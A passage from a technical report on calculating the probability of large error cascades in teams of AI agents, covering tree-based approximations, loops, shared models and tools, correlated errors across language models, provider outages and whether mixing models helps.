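TDA accepts the errors of loopy belief propagation in each agent's own risk, and uses SDP to restore much of the dependence between agents. Burkholz introduced it for threshold models and similar response functions, and Burkholz and Quackenbush adapted it to the independent cascade model. That version has four steps:

1. Run loopy belief propagation on the whole network. The message from agent *i* to agent *j* is *p*(*i*→*j*) = 1 − (1 − *ρ*ᵢ) Π (1 − *w*(*n*→*i*) *p*(*n*→*i*)), where the product runs over all neighbours *n* of *i* except *j*.
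2. Choose a spanning tree, which keeps just enough edges to connect all the agents without a loop. A random one is sufficient, but keeping the strongest channels should lose less information.
3. Replace each removed edge with two independent copies. If the edge between *i* and *j* is gone, *i* gets its own copy of *j*, which fails with probability *p*(*j*→*i*), and *j* gets a copy of *i*. A copy can make its agent fail but doesn't count towards the cascade size. In effect, the seed probability of *i* rises to 1 − (1 − *ρ*ᵢ) Π (1 − *w*(*j*→*i*) *p*(*j*→*i*)), where the product runs over the lost neighbours *j*.
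4. Run SDP on the tree with the raised seed probabilities.

In a threshold model, the third step changes the response function instead. If *H*(*a*) is the probability that an agent has failed by the time *a* of its neighbours have, the new function is *H*′(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* copies have failed) × *H*(*a* + *s*). The preprint applies this average to the probability that an agent fails exactly when its *a*-th neighbour does. At *a* = 0, that version omits agents that would have failed with fewer than *s* failed copies, so a program should use *H*.

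The copies don't change each agent's risk from the first step, because the messages that solve the equations on the full network also solve them on the tree. TDA's expected cascade size therefore equals that of loopy belief propagation for any choice of tree, so TDA can improve the shape of the distribution but can't correct its mean.

### Three agents in a triangle

The smallest loop has three agents that all read one another. Suppose each agent is a seed with probability 0.1, and a failure crosses each edge with probability 0.5. All six messages are equal by symmetry, and each sender has only one neighbour besides the receiver, so the messages' common value *p* satisfies *p* = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.5*p*), which gives *p* = 0.182.

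Removing one edge leaves a chain. The two agents that lost the edge each get a copy of the other, which raises their seed probabilities from 0.1 to 0.182. The middle agent keeps 0.1. SDP on this chain gives the second row, and listing the eight patterns of open and closed edges gives the first:

| | No failures | One | Two | Three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 72.9% | 6.1% | 6.8% | 14.3% | 0.624 |
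| TDA | 60.2% | 15.1% | 12.3% | 12.4% | 0.769 |

TDA overstates the average by 23% and understates the chance of a complete failure by 13%. It is still much better than treating the agents as independent. Multiplying the three agents' risks under loopy belief propagation, 0.256 each, gives only a 1.7% chance of a complete failure.

The first column shows where the excess comes from. With probability 0.9³ = 0.729, no agent is a seed and nothing fails. In TDA, a copy can fail even though the agent it represents is working, so a cascade can begin without any real seed. In the independent cascade model, the probability of no failures in any network is the product of all the (1 − *ρ*ᵢ), so operators can compare this product with TDA's figure and treat a large gap as a warning.

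TDA's estimate of the tail is too low for a different reason. In the real triangle, an error that fails to cross one edge can still arrive through the third agent, so two agents that are already likely to fail together become even more likely to do so. TDA adds the same extra risk but spreads it over independent copies, so the extra risk falls less often on the runs in which the other agents fail.

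### How TDA performed in tests

In the published tests, Burkholz compared TDA with a million simulated cascades on each network, using the same two models and parameters as on her tree of 181 nodes. On a network of 4,475 companies linked by ownership, TDA matched the simulations for both models. On a random network of 543 nodes, which she kept small so that it would have some short loops, TDA placed the peaks correctly but slightly underestimated the variance.

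Both networks are nearly trees. The ownership network has a mean degree of 2.08, so TDA removes only about 180 of its roughly 4,650 edges, or 4%. The random network has a mean degree of 2.25, and TDA removes about 11% of its edges. In the refund team, TDA would have to remove three of the seven edges.

Burkholz and Quackenbush tested TDA on denser networks. One links 201 microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, in gastrointestinal cancer. Failures spread so easily in this network that the researchers lowered the seed probability to 0.01. TDA then agreed well with the simulations, which surprised them. On the YouTube network, belief propagation had overestimated the average. The researchers therefore gave each lost neighbour only its own seed probability, then shifted the distribution to match the simulated average. The shift corrects the mean but not the width, so it gives little assurance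 that the tail is right.

They also varied the mean degree and the amount of clustering in random networks. TDA lost little accuracy when the mean degree was high but the network had few triangles and other short loops, or when clustering was fairly high but the mean degree was low. It did worse when both were high, as they often are in small agent teams. Where there are many short loops, well-connected nodes fail together more often than TDA predicts, so it underestimates the variance.

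The sweeps use the same error measure as the comparison with sampling. This measure averages over all cascade sizes, so a low error is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for very large cascades.

### Why tree calculations often work anyway

Clustering alone is a poor guide to whether a tree calculation will fail. Melnik, Hackett and colleagues (2010), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Tree-Based Theory for Networks with Clustering*, compared such calculations with simulations on 13 real networks of 297 to 190,914 nodes. Their theory uses only the nodes' degrees and how often nodes of different degrees are neighbours. It was accurate for Facebook users at the University of Oklahoma, where on average 23% of the pairs of a user's friends are friends with each other, but inaccurate for the western US power grid, where the figure is only 8%.

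The typical distance between nodes predicts the error much better than clustering does. Melnik and colleagues randomly rewired each network, preserving each node's degree and how often nodes of each degree link to each other, and compared the average number of steps between two nodes before and after. They suggest that the theory is reliable if the original distance exceeds the rewired one by less than a tenth of the mean degree. In the power grid, the distance is 19.0 steps before rewiring and 8.6 after, a difference of 3.9 times the mean degree. On logarithmic scales, the excess distance divided by the mean degree explains 94% of the variation in the error, whereas clustering explains 9%.

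A plausible reason is that an edge that closes a local loop does not lead to a new part of the network. If the network has enough other edges to keep distances short, a failure reaches new parts about as easily as in a random network. Melnik and colleagues could derive the link between distance and error only for a class of networks without clustering, and they call for research into its cause.

This rule has limits for cascades. When all agents had the same threshold, the theory was inaccurate even for the Facebook networks. The tests also covered only the average size of cascades, not the probability of very large ones.

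*Network cloning unfolds the effect of clustering on dynamical processes* (Faqeeh, Melnik and Gleeson, 2014) describes a way to measure the effect of short loops directly. An operator makes *L* copies of the network and, for every edge between *i* and *j*, links each copy of *i* to a different, randomly chosen copy of *j*. All agents keep their degrees and the degrees of their neighbors, but each triangle closes again with probability only 1/*L*. Message passing is accurate on the cloned network if *L* is large enough, so comparing simulated average cascade sizes on the original and cloned networks isolates the effect of the loops. The cloned network joins *L* teams together, so its distribution of cascade sizes can't be used as the distribution for one team.

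### When loops make cascades larger

Loops also affect the cascade itself. Whether they help or hinder its spread depends on how agents respond to a second failed neighbour. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) gives a simple counting argument for networks in which every agent has *z* neighbours. *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the probabilities that an agent fails after one and after two of its neighbours have failed.

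Take a failed agent and two of its neighbours. If they are not linked, each fails with probability *F*₁ and then has *z* − 1 other neighbours to expose, so together they expose 2*F*₁(*z* − 1) agents on average. If they are linked, each has only *z* − 2 others to expose, but a neighbour that resisted the first failure may give way when the other neighbour fails too. The average is then 2*F*₁(*z* − 2)(1 + *F*₂ − *F*₁). The triangle helps the cascade if

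*F*₂ − *F*₁ > 1/(*z* − 2).

At the point where global cascades become possible, the independent cascade model never meets this condition, so triangles make its cascades smaller. Threshold models can meet it. With five neighbours, *F*₁ is 0.25 at that point, and triangles enlarge cascades if *F*₂ is above 0.58. *F*₂ is about 0.91 if thresholds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, but 0.5 if they are spread evenly. For the normal distribution, Hackett and colleagues found that triangles enlarge cascades when agents have between 4 and 28 neighbours and shrink them otherwise. Their simulations with three and five neighbours agreed with this.

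*Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks* (2015) found a similar split for cascades that start from one agent. Clustering made a global cascade less likely when thresholds were low. It made one more likely when thresholds were higher, because triangles spread failure to agents that fail only after two of their neighbours have. Close-knit groups are therefore most dangerous in teams whose agents ignore an error from one neighbour but accept it from two.

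### Exact and nearly exact methods

The junction tree algorithm removes loops by grouping agents into overlapping clusters that are connected as a tree. A message between two clusters must cover every combination of states of the agents they share, so the computation grows exponentially with cluster size. Burkholz notes that the algorithm would make the first step of TDA exact but does not scale to large networks. She also suggests running SDP on a junction tree, which would give the exact distribution, but did not try it.

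The method would need little computation for some agent teams. In the refund team, clusters of three are enough, each containing the planner, the reviewer and one worker. Adding a worker adds another cluster of the same size, so the computation would still be manageable for a team with two coordinating agents and hundreds of workers, provided the workers do not talk to each other. If every agent reads every other, the whole team forms a single cluster and the method saves no computation.

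A second approach enlarges the neighbourhood from which each agent receives messages. In *Message passing on networks with loops* (Cantwell and Newman, 2019), this neighbourhood includes an agent's own edges and all paths of up to *r* steps between its neighbours. The calculation averages over all patterns of open and closed edges within the neighbourhood and treats the branches outside it as independent. With *r* = 0 the method is ordinary message passing, with *r* = 1 it handles triangles exactly, and with *r* = 2 it also handles loops of four agents.

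They tested the method on a network of 13,861 scientists linked by joint papers and a network of 10,680 users of PGP encryption. Ordinary message passing gave clearly wrong results, especially for the average size of small clusters. The version with *r* = 1 was almost perfect in most cases, and *r* = 2 was accurate in all of them, although they sampled only eight random patterns for each neighbourhood instead of listing them all. In sparse networks the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes, but the number of messages can grow exponentially if loops are very common.

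Cantwell and Newman's method also calculates the size distribution of the cluster of agents joined to each node by open edges. In the independent cascade model with equal transmission in both directions, that cluster is the cascade that starts from the node as a single seed. In the triangle, a cascade from one seed reaches one, two or three agents with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. With several seeds, the clusters can overlap, and the method doesn't give the total number of agents reached. *Message passing for epidemiological interventions on networks with loops* (2025) applies the same neighbourhoods to cascades that unfold over time, but it calculates each node's probability of infection rather than the distribution of cascade sizes.

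A third approach, which Hackett and colleagues use for the expected cascade size, treats each triangle as a unit. For any one agent in a triangle, each of the other two either fails regardless of the other (probability *α*), fails only if the other does (*β*) or survives regardless (*γ*). Exactly one of these two fails with probability 2*αγ*, and both fail with probability *α*² + 2*αβ*. In the triangle of three agents, *α* = 0.1 and *β* = *γ* = 0.45, which gives 0.09 and 0.10. The first agent then fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.09 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.75) = 0.208. Multiplying by three gives the exact average number of failures, 0.624.

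*A generating-function approach to modelling complex contagion on clustered networks* (Keating, Gleeson and O'Sullivan, 2023) extends the idea to the full distribution of cascade sizes. It uses a multi-type branching process, in which each type is a link or triangle with a given number of failed agents. A triangle with one newly failed agent can produce zero, one or two further failures. If it produces one, the remaining agent is exposed a second time and may respond differently. Each newly failed agent also starts new branches through its other links and triangles. Adding up the sizes of all the branches gives the size distribution for cascades that start from one agent and stay small compared with the network.

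The method was tested on a random network of 5,000 nodes with many triangles. When every exposure had the same 5% chance of success, ignoring the triangles made almost no difference. When the first exposure had a 2% chance of success and the second had a 21.6% chance, ignoring the triangles made the predicted cascades too small.

The method was less accurate for large cascades in real networks. In a network of 379 scientists, it correctly predicted how often cascades of up to three nodes occurred, which made up 99.2% of the total, but it predicted too few large ones. Keating and colleagues repeated the simulations on random networks of about the same size made only of links and triangles, and most of the discrepancy disappeared. They conclude that the discrepancy probably comes from larger cliques, which their method splits into triangles and links. Including larger cliques would require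 so many equations that a program would have to derive them.

### Six ways to connect five agents

The same five agents can face very different risks depending on which agents read which others' output. In the table, each agent is again a seed with probability 0.1, and a failure crosses each edge with probability 0.5 in either direction. The hierarchy has a manager with two subordinates, one of which directs two workers. The figures are exact and come from listing every pattern of open and closed edges.

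| Layout | Edges | Average, exact | Average, TDA | All five fail, exact | All five fail, TDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Hierarchy | 4 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Star | 4 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Ring | 5 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| Refund team | 7 | 1.52 | 2.76 | 16.2% | 16.6% |
| All-to-all | 10 | 1.84 | 4.44 | 30.0% | 61.6% |

SDP is exact for chains, hierarchies and stars because they are trees. It is no longer exact if a worker at the bottom of a hierarchy reports to two managers or reads a colleague's work, since either creates a loop.

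Adding a channel between the two ends of the chain turns it into a ring. This raises the average by a fifth but makes a complete failure 2.4 times as likely, because a single break no longer stops the error. TDA captures only about a third of that increase. Junction-tree clusters of three agents are enough to solve a ring of any length exactly.

TDA's estimate of the chance that the whole refund team fails is nearly right, but only because two errors happen to cancel. TDA overstates the average number of failures by 81% and understates how strongly the agents fail together. It also gives a 13% chance that no agent fails, when the true chance is 59%.

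In the all-to-all team, which is the usual layout for a debate, TDA overestimates the chance of a complete failure by a factor of two. Its equations treat each newly failed agent as having three more agents to infect, each with probability 0.5, so failures multiply as if there were always new agents to reach. Rewiring cannot change a network in which every agent is already connected to every other, so the excess distance is zero and the distance rule from Melnik and colleagues wrongly predicts that TDA will be accurate. The rule comes from networks of hundreds of nodes or more and should not be used for small teams. If the agents in a debate are alike, the formula for complete networks from Burkholz and colleagues gives the exact distribution.

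The comparison between layouts also assumes that agents are equally receptive in every layout. In the codeword experiment by Xie and colleagues, an agent passed on the word with probability 0.92 per round in a one-way chain, but only 0.37 when everyone read everyone. If we use these values as transmission probabilities, all five agents fail with probability 7.4% in the one-way chain and 18.5% in the all-to-all team, which makes complete failure 2.5 times as likely in the all-to-all team instead of eight times. But a debate usually lasts several rounds, and each round gives a wrong claim another chance to spread.

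## Shared models and shared tools

Unlike a loop, a shared model or tool usually doesn't appear in the communication graph, because the agents that use it may never exchange a message. The refund team's search tool is an example. A fault in a shared model or tool is a common cause, meaning that it makes several agents fail together. Even if the graph is a tree, this breaks the independence that SDP requires. Reid and colleagues list a version of this problem among six ways multi-agent systems fail. They call it monoculture collapse, meaning that agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

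### A hundred agents that never communicate

The effect is easiest to see without contagion. Suppose 100 agents work separately and each fails with probability 0.1. If they fail independently, the number of failures has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the chance of 30 or more failures is about 2.4 in 100 million.

Now suppose all the agents run on the same model, which is faulty one time in ten. An agent fails with probability 0.55 if the model is faulty and 0.05 if it isn't. Its overall chance of failing is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the average number of failures is still 10. But when the model is faulty, about 55 agents fail, and almost never fewer than 30. The chance of 30 or more failures is therefore about 0.1, roughly four million times as high as before. Testing a single agent on many separate tasks would give the same failure rate in both cases.

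### Fixing the state of the shared part

The agents in this example are dependent only because nobody knows in advance whether the model is faulty. Once its state is fixed, they fail independently again. The distribution of the cascade size is therefore an average over the possible states *x* of the shared part:

P(*C* = *a*) = Σₓ P(state *x*) × P(*C* = *a*, given state *x*).

An operator runs SDP once for each state, using that state's seed and transmission probabilities, and averages the resulting distributions. Both probabilities can differ between states. If a reviewer uses the same faulty model as the workers, it may also be more likely to accept their errors.

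Take the coordinator and two workers from the worked example of SDP, where a failure crosses each channel with probability 0.5. If they share the model just described, two runs are enough:

| | No failures | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sound (90%) | 85.7% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Model faulty (10%) | 9.1% | 13.9% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Weighted average | 78.1% | 6.5% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
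| Independent seeds, 0.1 each | 72.9% | 10.1% | 9.2% | 7.75% |

The shared model barely changes the chance that all three agents fail, because errors already spread easily between them. In some teams it even lowers the chance that every agent fails. In the refund team without its reviewer, all four agents fail with probability *ρ*(2 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the seed probability. This is 19% with independent seeds of 0.1, but with the shared model it is 0.9 × 9.75% + 0.1 × 79.75%, or 16.75%. The chance falls because a single seed is often enough to make the whole team fail, and a common cause concentrates the seeds in fewer runs. A common cause therefore raises the chance of a large failure most where that failure would otherwise require many separate errors.

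The method is exact if all seeds, thresholds and transmissions are independent once the state of the shared part is fixed. Burkholz and Quackenbush suggest extending their algorithms to uncertain parameters, and this state can be treated as one such parameter.

The number of runs can become a problem, since *s* shared parts with two states each have 2ˢ combined states. At the speed Burkholz and Quackenbush report for their tree of 181 nodes, 20 shared parts would take about 14 minutes and 30 parts nearly ten days. Two shortcuts help:

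- If only one branch of the tree uses a part, the program can compute that branch's messages for each state and average them before sending them on. Ten branches that each have their own tool then need 20 short runs, one per branch and state, instead of 1,024 runs of the whole tree.
- States in which many parts are faulty at once may be rare enough to skip. If ten parts are each faulty 1% of the time, independently, 56 runs cover every state with at most two faults. The skipped states have a total probability of 0.011%, so the estimated tail can't be too low by more than that.

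If a group of agents has a complicated shared dependence that stays within the group, an operator can also simulate that group separately and join the result to the rest with SDP.

### Factor models from credit risk

Analysts of credit risk have a similar problem. Most borrowers do not infect one another, but a recession makes many of them default together. In a one-factor model, each borrower *i* has a score

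√*r* × *Z* + √(1 − *r*) × *ε*ᵢ,

where *Z* is a normally distributed factor that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and *ε*ᵢ is the borrower's own luck. The number *r* sets how much of the score is shared. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a fixed limit. Once *Z* is fixed, defaults are independent, so this is the same repair with a continuous range of states. For AI agents, *Z* could represent the difficulty of the task, and an operator could run SDP for, say, 50 values of it.

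The choice of factor model strongly affects the tail. Every row of the next table describes 100 agents that do not communicate. Each agent fails with probability 0.1, and the failures of any two agents have a correlation of 0.25. The rows differ only in the form of the shared influence.

| Shared influence | 30 or more fail | 80 or more fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, as above | 10% | below 1 in 10 million | practically never |
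| Normally distributed factor | 10% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| Common shock: all fail with probability 2.7%, otherwise each with probability 7.5% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

An operator who knew only the average and the correlation could not tell these three systems apart. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies a general theorem to show that for three or more models, pairwise correlations can't determine the probability that all of them fail. In the common-shock model, *m* agents all fail with probability

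π + (1 − π)*α*ᵐ,

where π is the probability of the shock and *α* is each agent's failure probability without it. As *m* grows, this probability falls only to π, whereas the factor model predicts that it falls to zero.

Chen tested the factor model on 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A one-factor model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, and a version with a separate correlation for every pair predicted 2.3%. The one-factor prediction was correct for pairs of models but about 2.5 times too low for the full set. Chen compares this with credit models, where a correlation that fits typical losses is too low for extreme ones.

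Some of the excess may come from the benchmark, because an incorrect reference answer would also make every model appear to fail. Whatever the exact size of the excess, an operator estimating a tail should give many agents the same tasks separately and record how many fail on each task, because a table of pairwise correlations doesn't include those counts.

### A tool that agents can corrupt

So far, the state of the shared part did not depend on what the agents did, but agents can change the state of many shared parts. For example, an agent can write a false claim to a shared memory, and others may then read it. The team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shared a database in this way.

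A shared tool that the cascade can corrupt acts as another node that can fail and make others fail. If all *N* agents in a tree use it, it adds *N* edges and creates *N* − 1 independent loops, so TDA would have to remove as many edges as the original tree contained. Fixing the tool's state in advance doesn't work either, because whether the tool becomes corrupted depends on the cascade.

If failures are irreversible, there is still an exact solution. It compares two runs of the same team, with the same threshold for each agent and the same random outcome for each transmission. In the first run, the tool stays sound whatever happens. In the second, it is corrupted from the start. The final cascade sizes are *C*₀ and *C*₁. Every agent that fails in the first run also fails in the second, because a corrupted tool can only add failures.

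The real cascade follows the first run until an agent corrupts the tool. If none does, its final size is *C*₀. If one does, its final size is *C*₁, the same as if the tool had been corrupted from the start. Every agent that would have failed under an early corruption eventually meets the same conditions under a late one. A late corruption can't cause extra failures either, because the second run already contains every failure that a corrupted tool can produce.

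Suppose each failed agent corrupts the tool with probability *c*, independently of everything else. If *b* agents fail in the first run, the tool stays sound with probability (1 − *c*)ᵇ. The distribution of the real cascade size is then

P(*C* = *a*) = (1 − *c*)ᵃ P(*C*₀ = *a*) + P(*C*₁ = *a*) − Σ_b (1 − *c*)ᵇ P(*C*₀ = *b* and *C*₁ = *a*).

The first term covers cascades that do not corrupt the tool. The other two give the probability that the second run has size *a* and the tool becomes corrupted. The last term needs the joint distribution of the two runs, because the low thresholds that let a cascade reach the tool also make the second run larger.

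A small example shows the size of the error. Three agents do not communicate but share a tool, and any agent that fails corrupts it, so *c* = 1. Each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1. It fails by itself if the number is below 0.1, and it fails with a corrupted tool if the number is below 0.5. At least one agent fails by itself with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and all three fail with a corrupted tool with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Multiplying these gives 0.034 as the probability that all three fail. The correct probability is 0.125 − 0.4³ = 0.061, nearly twice as high. The subtracted term is the probability that all three numbers lie between 0.1 and 0.5, in which case no agent fails by itself and the tool is never corrupted.

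On a larger tree, each agent is in one of three states: it never fails, it fails only if the tool is corrupted, or it fails in either case. Burkholz and Quackenbush state that SDP generalises to models with more than two states per node, as this calculation requires. A program doesn't have to store a table of both sizes, because *C*₀ appears only in the factor (1 − *c*)ᵇ. It can count the failures in the second run and multiply by 1 − *c* for each agent that also fails in the first.

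Several corruptible tools are much harder to handle, since whether each agent fails then depends on which combination of tools is corrupted. If corruption can only do harm, this dependence can take 6 forms with two tools, 20 with three and 168 with four. The argument also assumes that the tool stays corrupted and that every agent that uses it eventually encounters the error. If agents read the tool only once, those that read it early may avoid the error, and the order of events matters again.

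### The message as a shared influence

Copies of a model also react to a message in the same way. The agents that Baumann and Starnini measured were much more likely to pass on some posts than others, and when the post changes, that probability changes for every copy at once. The shared state should therefore include the content of the claim.

Suppose an error has to pass through six such agents in a row, and its content is equally likely to resemble any of the four posts. With one of three neighbours sharing, the measured probabilities of an agent passing it on are 0.82, 0.23, 0.20 and 0.02. The most persuasive claim therefore gets through all six agents 30% of the time and the others almost never, so the error's overall chance of getting through is 7.6%. Using the average of the four probabilities, 0.32, for every step would give only 0.1%. Nearly all the risk comes from one kind of claim,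 and a test that used only the other three would miss it.

Even for a fixed message, copies of a model are independent only to the extent that the model's output is random. If the model always chose its most likely next word, copies with identical prompts would give the same answer, apart from small technical variations, and so would share one threshold. Agents in a real team usually have different prompts and histories, which should make their answers less alike, but how much less has to be measured.

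### How often models make the same mistake

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between copies of a model. The researchers asked small open-weight models to choose between a true answer and a common misconception. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for different models. For copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 as the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.3 to 1.0.

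A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent agents:

*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × correlation).

With a correlation of 0.68, the effective number can't exceed 1/0.68, or about 1.5, however many copies there are. In their experiment, it stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 for teams of 5 to 40 copies, and larger teams were no more accurate. The formula describes how reliable an average or a vote is, so it can't replace a tail estimate. All three systems in the table of shared influences have an effective number of 3.9, but their chances of total failure are very different.

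Part of the correlation between copies of a model comes from training. Begin and colleagues compared the same models before and after preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to produce the answers people prefer. In the Tulu 3 models, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models, mainly using their answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choice. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies. Random choice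 is a low baseline, since models with nothing in common can choose the same wrong answer because it looks plausible, but the reason agents make the same mistake hardly matters for a cascade.

Newer studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so a unanimous panel of reviewers is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Some of the 51 items may be ambiguous, because the answer counted as correct was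 the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared pairs from 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) did the same for forecasts of real events. The measured correlations cover a wide range:

| Source | Models compared | Task | Correlation of errors |
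|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Copies of one model | Common misconceptions | 0.68 |
| Begin and colleagues | Different small models | Common misconceptions | 0.40 |
| Kohli | Nine models, seven companies | Relations between sentences | 0.33–0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Same family | True or false claims, read from internal activations | 0.36 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Different families | True or false claims, read from internal activations | 0.26 |
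| Chen | 67 models | Mathematics with open answers | 0.53 |
| Chen | 52 models | Multiple-choice science | 0.25 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Different models | Forecasts | 0.77 |

The correlation in the 100-agent example was 0.25, at the low end of this range. Independence is therefore a poor starting assumption even for agents that run on different companies' models.

Estimates of how often models fail together also depend on the question format. When Chen gave models the same science questions without answer options, the share of questions that every model got wrong rose from about zero to 12.7%. Deployed agents mostly write open answers, so multiple-choice tests may understate their joint failures. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), the inferred correlation also depends on which other models are in the comparison. When the models are very similar, a statistical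 analysis tends to attribute their shared errors to hard questions instead of to the models. This distinction matters for choosing a remedy but not for estimating the probability of very large cascades, because a hard task can also cause many agents to fail together.

Operators can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues present two models with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. This gives a lower bound on how often they accept the same false claim, but it misses every case where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

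### When a shared service fails

Besides a model's beliefs, agents can share a provider. On 23 November 2026, requests to many of Anthropic's models failed unusually often for 78 minutes. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), which quotes the company's official updates, lists Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among them. Mixing these five models would have given a team of agents little protection, because all five were affected at the same time.

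Using models from several companies may not prevent simultaneous failures. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) describes as unusual. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem and OpenAI a routing error, according to *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026). SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the partners that use the centre. Public information did not establish a common cause for all three outages.

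ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add on* reports that users of X suggested people who lost access to Grok and Claude may have switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If so, the outage was partly a cascade, like breaking fibres passing their load to the remaining ones. An operator whose agents automatically switch to a backup provider should therefore not assume that the backup will fail independently of the main provider.

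An agent that stops working is easier to notice than one that passes on a false claim, so these outages are weak evidence of how errors spread. But they show that a list of shared parts should include providers and data centres as well as models and tools. If a service that every agent needs is down 0.2% of the time, the chance that the whole team stops is at least 0.2%, however reliable the agents are.

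### Whether to mix models

The obvious protection against a faulty model is to use several. Suppose the 100 separate agents are divided equally among one, two or four models, and each model is faulty one time in ten, independently of the others:

| Number of models | At least one model is faulty | 30 or more agents fail | 45 or more agents fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 11% | 1.0% |
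| 4 | 34% | 3% | 0.13% |

Adding a second model makes it ten times less likely that 45 or more agents fail, but doesn't reduce the chance that 30 or more fail, because one faulty model out of two already causes about 30 failures. Adding models also stops helping if some faults affect every model. If such a fault occurs in one task in a hundred, the chance of 45 or more failures stays near 1%, however many models the team uses.

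The first column shows a drawback of diversity. When a team uses more models, at least one is more likely to be faulty. This is harmless as long as the faulty model's errors stay with its own agents, but if one wrong claim can mislead the whole team, each additional model is another possible source of complete failure. This is why the refund team without its reviewer was slightly safer with a shared model than with independent errors. Diversity helps most when agents check one another's claims well, and it can do harm when they accept those claims readily.

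For pairs of models that check each other, the benefit can be small. Gorbett and colleagues show that two models both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + correlation × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that each model accepts one. If both are 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint error from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 17.3% would achieve the same without any change of model family. In their measurements, choosing models from different families reduced joint errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activations, but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A more accurate reviewer may therefore be a better investment than a more different one.

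A weaker model can also make a vote less accurate. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a set of 15 models. On a hard set of questions, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member of the group. When the models were about equally accurate, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. On the questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models reached 84.3%, while the best model alone reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

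Truly different models may be hard to find. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models from 20 providers and found little variety to exploit and only a modest link between variety and joint failure. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes training models to reduce the probability that several fail on the same case, instead of each model's own error rate.

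Giving agents different roles is a cheaper way to make them differ than using different models. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model distinct roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. The correlation of their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, almost as low as the 0.40 found between different models, with no measurable loss of accuracy. But roles can't protect against an outage or a corrupted tool, and the result comes from one small model answering two-option questions. Before paying for a second model, an operator could test whether different roles also reduce the number of tasks on which most of the team fails.

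## Agents that recover, remember and answer back

Every calculation so far treats failure as permanent, but agents in a working team can correct themselves. They may also accept the same error again later, as the refund team's planner could. Recovery usually limits how many agents are wrong at once. It also makes the risk of large cascades harder to calculate, because the outcome depends on when each event happens.

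### Why the order of events starts to matter

If each agent has a fixed threshold and never recovers, the order in which agents act doesn't affect which ones eventually fail, so SDP can ignore time. Suppose the same team runs twice with the same seeds but in a different order, and some agents fail only in the first run. Take the one that failed earliest. The neighbours that failed before it also fail in the second run, so they reach its threshold there too and it must fail, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument covers the independent cascade model if we draw the outcome of every attempt in advance.

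The argument fails if agents can recover. For example, two agents might each copy the other's latest answer, with one starting out right and the other wrong. Whichever acts first adopts the other's answer, so both end up wrong if the right agent goes first and right if the wrong one does. If they act at the same time, they swap answers every round and never settle.

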